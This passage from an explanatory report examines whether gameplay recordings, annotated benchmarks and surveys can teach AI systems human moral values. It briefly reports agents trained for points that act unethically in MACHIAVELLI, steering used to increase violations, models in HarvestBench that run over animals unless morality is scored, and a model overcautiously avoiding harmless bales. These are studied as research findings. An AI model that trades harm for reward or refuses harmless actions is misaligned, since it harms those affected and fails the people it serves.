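| Different people | 75% | 73% |
| Simulated person who always follows the same rule | 88% | 89% |

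A model of someone's Monday answers agreed with her Tuesday model only about six percentage points more often than with a model of someone else. But much of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the method. Even a simulated person with fixed rules produced models that disagreed in more than 11% of cases, because 60 questions are not enough to determine a rule exactly.

Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap of about seven to nine points as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. Random error could also explain the gap. The simulated person made no random errors, but a real person with stable values would still sometimes choose inconsistently when the options seem nearly equal, and this alone would lower the agreement between her models. A fairer comparison would use a simulated person with fixed weights who chooses inconsistently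 as often as the participants did.

If people waver randomly around stable weights, asking more questions will produce a better estimate of those weights. If the weights change with mood or circumstances, asking more questions in one session will only make the estimate for that day more precise. Researchers would then have to spread the questions over several days, and might find that a person has no single set of weights to estimate.

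Random changes in people's answers distort totals less. If 60% of people usually favor one patient and each person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, about 57% of the recorded answers will favor that patient, which is a smaller majority but still a majority. But in one of the controversial cases, one patient received only 52.9% of the choices, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that such a narrow lead is hard to trust when people change their answers this often.

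Some people who change their answers may be indifferent. A participant who sees no moral difference between two patients can pick one today and the other tomorrow without contradicting herself. Because the choice still matters to the patients, Boerstler and colleagues argue that an AI tool needs to model when people have no preference. Forcing people to choose, as the Moral Machine did, hides their indifference.

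Wavering also affects active learning, in which a computer chooses each question based on a person's earlier answers so that it can learn her preferences from fewer questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the usefulness of active learning depends on the model's assumptions and on how much people's answers vary. If the computer picks the questions whose answers it can predict least well, it will tend to ask about close calls, where a person's answer is most likely to change. Repeating a few of those questions on another day would show how far to trust the answers.

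## What game data can and cannot teach an AI system about values

Companies already train AI systems on enormous amounts of recorded play, but they do it to make the systems move, aim and steer like players, not share players' morals. No company or laboratory appears to have publicly described training an AI system's moral values on telemetry from commercial games. The closest work uses games adapted for research, such as the onion-sharing experiment with *Overcooked*.

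### What companies do with recorded play

General Intuition, a sister company of the gameplay clip-sharing service Medal, raised $220 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $6.2 billion, as Takahashi (2026) reports in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*. Its models learn from billions of videos labeled with the player's actions. Medal gives "player moved forward" and "goal was scored" as examples of these labels, and describes the aim as spatial intelligence, the kind of split-second judgment people use to dodge a crash. A label like "player fired" would be the same whether Alex shot the prisoner out of cruelty, out of curiosity or by mistake.

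Microsoft's Muse learned from *Bleeding Edge*, an online game in which teams of four fight each other. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Muse*, the training data include more than a billion images and controller actions, equal to over seven years of continuous play. Muse generates new gameplay sequences so designers can try out ideas. Its developers test whether these sequences obey the game's physics, vary, and keep a designer's changes. None of these tests concerns how the characters treat each other.

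Other projects also aim at skill. *NitroGen* (2026) describes an agent that learned to play hundreds of games from public videos that show the player's controller inputs on screen. *Cortex* (2026) puts that collection at 40,000 hours and mentions another with more than 8,300 hours of recorded human inputs. *GTAGym* (2026), which turns *Grand Theft Auto* missions into tasks for AI agents, reviews several similar systems, whose tests mostly check whether the agent completes its task. An agent that refused to go through with a torture scene, as some of Lange's respondents did, would fail such a test.

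### What a model learns by copying players

AI systems usually learn from recorded play through behavior cloning. A model learns to predict the player's next action from what is on the screen, then takes the action it predicts. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, behavior cloning does not estimate what the player wanted.

A model that perfectly imitates players reproduces the mix of behavior in its data. If 20% of players shoot a surrendering prisoner, it will shoot about one prisoner in five, although some of those players were acting a part and others wanted a bounty. If its input includes the last few minutes of play, it will tend to continue in the same style. One random act of cruelty could then make another more likely, because players who have just been cruel are often playing villains.

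Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, warn that imitation also copies the behavior of "novice or malicious players". They studied the problem with a morally neutral choice in *Bleeding Edge*, where players start on an island and leave it by one of three jump pads. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the same pad:

1. They trained a model to imitate 9,875 hours of play. It reached a pad 56% of the time.
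2. They trained it further on 300 successful examples, 100 for each pad. It now reached a pad 89% of the time, but still used all three.
3. They ranked its attempts by a simple rule, with the preferred pad first, the other pads second and failures last.
4. They trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and then trained the agent to earn a high predicted reward.

The agent learned to use the preferred pad consistently. With about 100 comparisons, the reward model could already match the rule more than 90% of the time. The agent learned how to reach the pads from the recordings, but the preference for one of them came from the researchers. A developer who wants a merciful agent would also have to supply that preference, for example by asking people to compare the agent's actions.

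Clips add another bias, because players choose which moments to share. Latent Space, a podcast about AI, describes General Intuition's training data as "peak human gameplay". Suppose 80 of every 100 players spare a prisoner and the other 20 shoot the prisoner, but players upload 10% of the shootings and only 2% of the merciful scenes. Shootings would then make up 56% of the clips.

This matters less if the aim is to teach a model how objects move. Takahashi reports that Pim de Witte, General Intuition's chief executive, says players have more accidents in simulators each day than drivers have in the United States. A model can learn what a skid looks like from videos of these crashes. But many players crash on purpose or don't mind crashing, so the videos are poor evidence of how much people would slow down to avoid hurting someone.

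### Letting annotators judge the choices

Researchers can also have people label harmful acts in a game instead of inferring values from players' choices. The best-known example is MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes, and annotators marked which options involve acts such as killing, deception or stealing. An AI agent plays the games for points, and researchers use the labels to measure the harm it does.

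*AI Deception* (2023) summarizes the original results. Agents trained by trial and error to score points, with no ethical restraints, achieved the most goals but also behaved unethically most often. GPT-4, then a leading language model, also faced a sharp trade-off between ethics and success.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested newer ways of restraining such agents in ten of the games. They trained classifiers on the annotators' labels to predict which options were harmful, and then mixed these predictions with the choices of an agent trained only for points:

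P(option) = (1 − α) × P(option for the points agent) + α × P(option for the classifiers)

If the points agent would rob someone with a probability of 90% and the classifiers favor robbery with a probability of only 10%, setting α to 0.5 makes the probability 50%. The table compares this method with others:

| Agent | Share of available points | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
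| Chooses at random | 12% | 100 |
| Trained only for points | 30% | 162 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for predicted harm | 28% | 106 |
| Trained for points, then steered with α = 0.5 | 16% | 100 |
| Steered entirely by the classifiers (α = 1) | 12% | 95 |
| Language model (Llama 2) | 13% | 104 |

The size of the trade-off between reward and ethical behavior in these games depends heavily on the method. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is necessary, but the agent penalized during training kept 89% of its lead in points over random play, while its violations fell almost to the random level. Steering an agent after training lets developers change its priorities without retraining it. Mujtaba and colleagues also used steering to increase violations, which shows that it can make a well-behaved agent worse.

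The violation scores add up violations over a whole playthrough, so an agent that gets further in the story may commit more of them because it faces more decisions. The language model's modest violation score doesn't show that it was ethical, since it earned barely more points than random play and may not have been pursuing any goal very effectively.

A total of violations also counts a lie and a killing as one each. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents with fewer killings tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the stories include these as milder alternatives. *CORDA* (2026) criticizes MACHIAVELLI for adding up violations without ranking them, so its totals can't show whether an agent puts the more important principle first. Annotators could rank the harms, but developers would then have to decide whose ranking to use.

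### Putting a price on harm

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) measured what language models would give up to avoid doing harm. In the game, a model drives a tractor to collect corn, and animals sometimes block the way. The model can drive over an animal without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually takes two units of fuel. The tank holds more than enough fuel to finish the harvest without hurting any animals.

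The game also has two kinds of objects that serve as controls. Hitting a rock uses up ten units of fuel and dents the tractor, so a model that keeps hitting rocks doesn't understand the game. A model that avoids hay bales as carefully as animals may just be cautious, because hitting a bale has no penalty and hurts nobody. All nine models avoided nearly every rock. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, avoided almost everything, and its messages cited possible damage to the bales as the reason for avoiding them.

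The results depended mostly on the instructions. One version included a score for the team's harvest, teamwork and "your morality", without defining what counted as moral. With these instructions, five of the six models that used step-by-step reasoning killed fewer than 6% of the animals they encountered. Without the line about morality, all six killed more than 84%.

Brazilek and colleagues regard choices like these as more revealing than asking a model about its values. But when the score includes morality, sparing an animal may be a way to earn points, like following a morality meter. In the earlier formula, the instruction could have increased either V or R. A version that asked the models to act morally but scored only the harvest would help separate these two explanations.

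### Predicting what people will choose

Records of human choices are much better suited to predicting people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments and rewrote each experiment as text. They trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict those choices and named the result Centaur.

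The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average score was equivalent to giving a participant's actual choice a 64% chance. The equivalent figure was 56% for the original Llama model and 57% for the specialized models psychologists had built for particular experiments. Centaur also predicted behavior in experiments that were not in its training data, including decisions from the Moral Machine. This is good evidence that people's behavior in many different tasks can help predict their answers to moral dilemmas.

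Centaur is not yet a good tool for learning what a particular person values. It uses a participant's earlier choices in an experiment to predict later ones, but its training data mostly lack information about age, personality and social background. Binz and colleagues want to add this information and acknowledge that most of their participants come from rich Western countries.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur models behavior without modeling the thinking behind it. They suggest that it could learn equally well from data that no serious theory of the mind would allow, such as data in which memories become easier to recall over time. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, compared with 35% for an artificial player's moves. This shows that training fitted Centaur to human behavior, but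 not that it would have failed to learn a different pattern if trained on one.

*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) adds that Centaur reads a story about a participant and predicts how the story will continue, without taking part in the experiment itself. If the text describes someone who has cheated in nine rounds, the best prediction for the tenth is probably that she will cheat again. Predicting this doesn't make Centaur dishonest, but a developer who let it act on the prediction would have a dishonest agent.

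Suppose an AI system accurately predicts that a user will probably spend her rent money on a game's loot boxes. It could warn her, offer her a discount on more boxes, or buy them for her because that is what she would do. The prediction is the same in all three cases, so its accuracy alone cannot show which response is right. As with the kind player who acts as a villain, even perfect predictions would not by themselves reveal what the user values.

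### Should a model match the Moral Machine?

Researchers also score language models by how closely their answers match people's. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* finds that larger models match the Moral Machine's human averages more closely, and that the gap shrinks as a power law of model size. This means that each tenfold increase in size shrinks the gap by the same proportion. For example, if the first increase cut the gap from 100 to 80, the next would cut it to 64.

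The paper argues that the Moral Machine is a useful test because developers are unlikely to have trained their models specifically on such dilemmas. That reduces one source of bias, but larger models may also have memorized more of what people have written about the Moral Machine's well-known results. A closer match to human answers could therefore come partly from reproducing the published average. Researchers could check this by testing models on dilemmas whose human answers are unpublished.

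Visitors' choices are a questionable target even for a model that works out the answers for itself. Visitors to the site tended to spare executives over homeless people, but mostly rejected this bias when they set the sliders. If two models differ only in that one shares the bias and the other ignores status, the biased model will score higher, although most visitors would probably prefer the other. The target also averages over countries that disagree and leaves out people who never visited the site.

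A match with human averages is also weak evidence that a model can follow instructions about what matters most. *CORDA* therefore gives models an explicit order of moral priorities and tests whether they apply it when principles conflict. For example, a hospital might tell a system to put saving lives before keeping waiting times short, and would need to know that the system will obey even if most people in a survey chose differently. This kind of test doesn't show whether the priorities are good.

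The Moral Machine's answers are a sound target for a model that predicts what the site's visitors would click, and developers could test the model's own recommendations separately. The same model might correctly predict that most visitors would spare an executive over someone of lower social status, and also advise that a car should ignore social status. If developers used a single score for agreement with people, they would count one of these answers as a mistake.

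### What people want a machine to do

People may also want a machine to follow different rules from the ones they follow themselves. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports a series of online surveys. In one, 76% of participants thought it would be more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy cars that would make this sacrifice, but for themselves they preferred a car that would always protect its passengers.

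People can consistently approve of cars that keep deaths as low as possible and still want to buy one that puts its passengers first. As in the prisoner's dilemma, everyone is safer if all cars minimize deaths, but each buyer is safer still if her own car is an exception. A company that inferred values from sales would conclude that people want cars to protect passengers, while one that looked at moral judgments would conclude the opposite. Both would have measured something real, the first what people choose for themselves and the second which rule they would approve for everyone.

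Bigman and Gray, and later Paulo and colleagues, found a related gap between people's forced choices and the rules they prefer. A car trained on the forced choices would favor women, even though most people reject that rule. It would also favor children, which has more support.

How people play a game can differ from how they want an AI system to act. A poker player who bluffs well may not want an AI assistant to bluff when it negotiates her salary, because her opponents agreed to play a game with bluffing and her employer didn't. She might also hold a machine to a higher standard because it isn't tired or frightened, or because it would repeat the same decision millions of times. More recordings of her poker games would improve a model's forecast of her next bluff, but to learn what she wants the assistant to do, somebody has to ask her.

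### A game built for the purpose

Researchers could design a game to avoid many of these problems. Suppose the player runs a ferry between islands after a flood. She earns coins by carrying cargo and can spend them on improving her boat. On some crossings, a stranger stranded by the flood asks for a ride he cannot pay for, and she has to leave some cargo behind to take him.

The game should randomly set the cost of helping with a ride at 0, 5, 10 or 20 coins. As with Maya and Kim, this separates a player's concern for others from her wish for points. The game should have no morality meter, and strangers should never return with gifts, because either would add a second reward for kindness.

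The experimental controls in *HarvestBench* would be useful here too. Sometimes the player could find an empty crate on the dock, which takes up as much room as a stranger but is worth nothing. If she takes crates as often as people, she may just want to fill the boat. A reef that damages the boat would show whether she has learned the game's controls. Before recruiting anyone, researchers could use a model like Centaur to look for prices at which players are likely to disagree, since Binz and colleagues suggest using it to try out experiments in advance.

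Each player should meet about 40 strangers, because one choice is too noisy. If a single choice has a reliability of 0.1, the formula given earlier for repeated choices puts the reliability of five at 0.36 and that of 40 at 0.82. The researchers should spread the meetings over several days, so that one bad mood doesn't affect them all, and give every player the same number of requests. In *HarvestBench*, models that spared animals had 24 to 30 encounters with them per shift, while the others had 5 or 6, because a spared animal was still there on the next trip. A raw count of decisions would therefore have given the models that spared animals several times as much weight.

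To reduce errors from the play frame, the game should ask players at the start whether they intend to play as themselves or as a character. After a few randomly chosen crossings, it could also ask why the player made the last choice. That would help distinguish a player who left a stranger behind to save coins from one who pressed the wrong button. Questions like these may make people behave better afterward, so half of the players should get none until the end. Comparing the two halves would show how much the questions changed players' behavior.

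A week later, researchers should ask the player what she endorses. They could describe a stranger and a price, then ask what she thinks she should do and what an automated ferry should do. She should answer before seeing a summary of her own choices, to avoid the problem with the Moral Machine's sliders. Afterward, she could read the summary and an objection from someone who chose differently, and revise her answers. The researchers should keep all these answers separate from the record of her play. If she left strangers behind but wants the automated ferry to take them, averaging the two would produce a policy that matches neither her choices nor her answers.

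Some players also need to make a choice with real consequences. After the last session, the researchers could pick 500 of the 10,000 players at random and invite them to donate part of their earnings from the study to people affected by a real flood. The money should be earned because generosity with a windfall predicted so little in Wang and Navarro-Martinez's experiments. With 500 people, a correlation of about 0.09 between play and giving would be statistically significant. The researchers should also check whether play over 40 ferry crossings predicts giving better than a short questionnaire, and whether it predicts a different kind of help, such as volunteering. If it doesn't, there is little reason to use the game data to estimate the values of the other 9,500 players.

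To limit the effects of self-selection and heavy players, the researchers should reweight the results by age, gender and country, count each player equally within their group, and compare the results with those of a representative sample paid to play.

### What players would have to agree to

Consent practices vary. Engadget's *Microsoft trained an AI model on a game no one played* reports that Microsoft recorded *Bleeding Edge* matches if players accepted the End User License Agreement, which permitted recording. Many people accept such agreements without reading them. Medal's users can opt out of AI training in the settings at any time, and Medal promises that this will remove all their past data.

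Researchers who use a game to study players' values should ask for permission separately from the game's license agreement. Players may not mind if a model learns from how they steer a boat, but may object if a company records whom they abandon and uses this to estimate their character. They need to know what the researchers will record, whether it will train an AI system, who else will see it and how to withdraw. Deleting a record doesn't by itself remove what a model has already learned from it, so the researchers should wait at least a few weeks before training to give players time to withdraw.

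Consent also makes the data more accurate. A player who agrees to take part can confirm that she is the person using the account, and researchers can link her play to her survey answers without secretly tracking her. For players under 18, a parent would also have to agree, which should reduce the number of teenagers whose play is attributed to their fathers.

But players who know that their choices will influence an AI system may play differently. Some will try to look good, and others may treat every crossing as a vote, as *inFamous* players could have done with their trophies. The researchers could tell everyone the purpose at the start and remind only a random half before each session. If the reminded players take more strangers on board, the difference roughly shows how much awareness of the purpose affects play, though the other half will not have forgotten it completely.

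Asking for consent creates another form of self-selection. Suppose 60% of players who would usually help the strangers agree to take part, but only 30% of those who would usually leave them behind. If the two groups were the same size, the helpful players would make up two-thirds of the data. The researchers cannot use the choices of people who refused, but they can publish how many refused and calculate how far the results would shift if those people had played differently from those who agreed.
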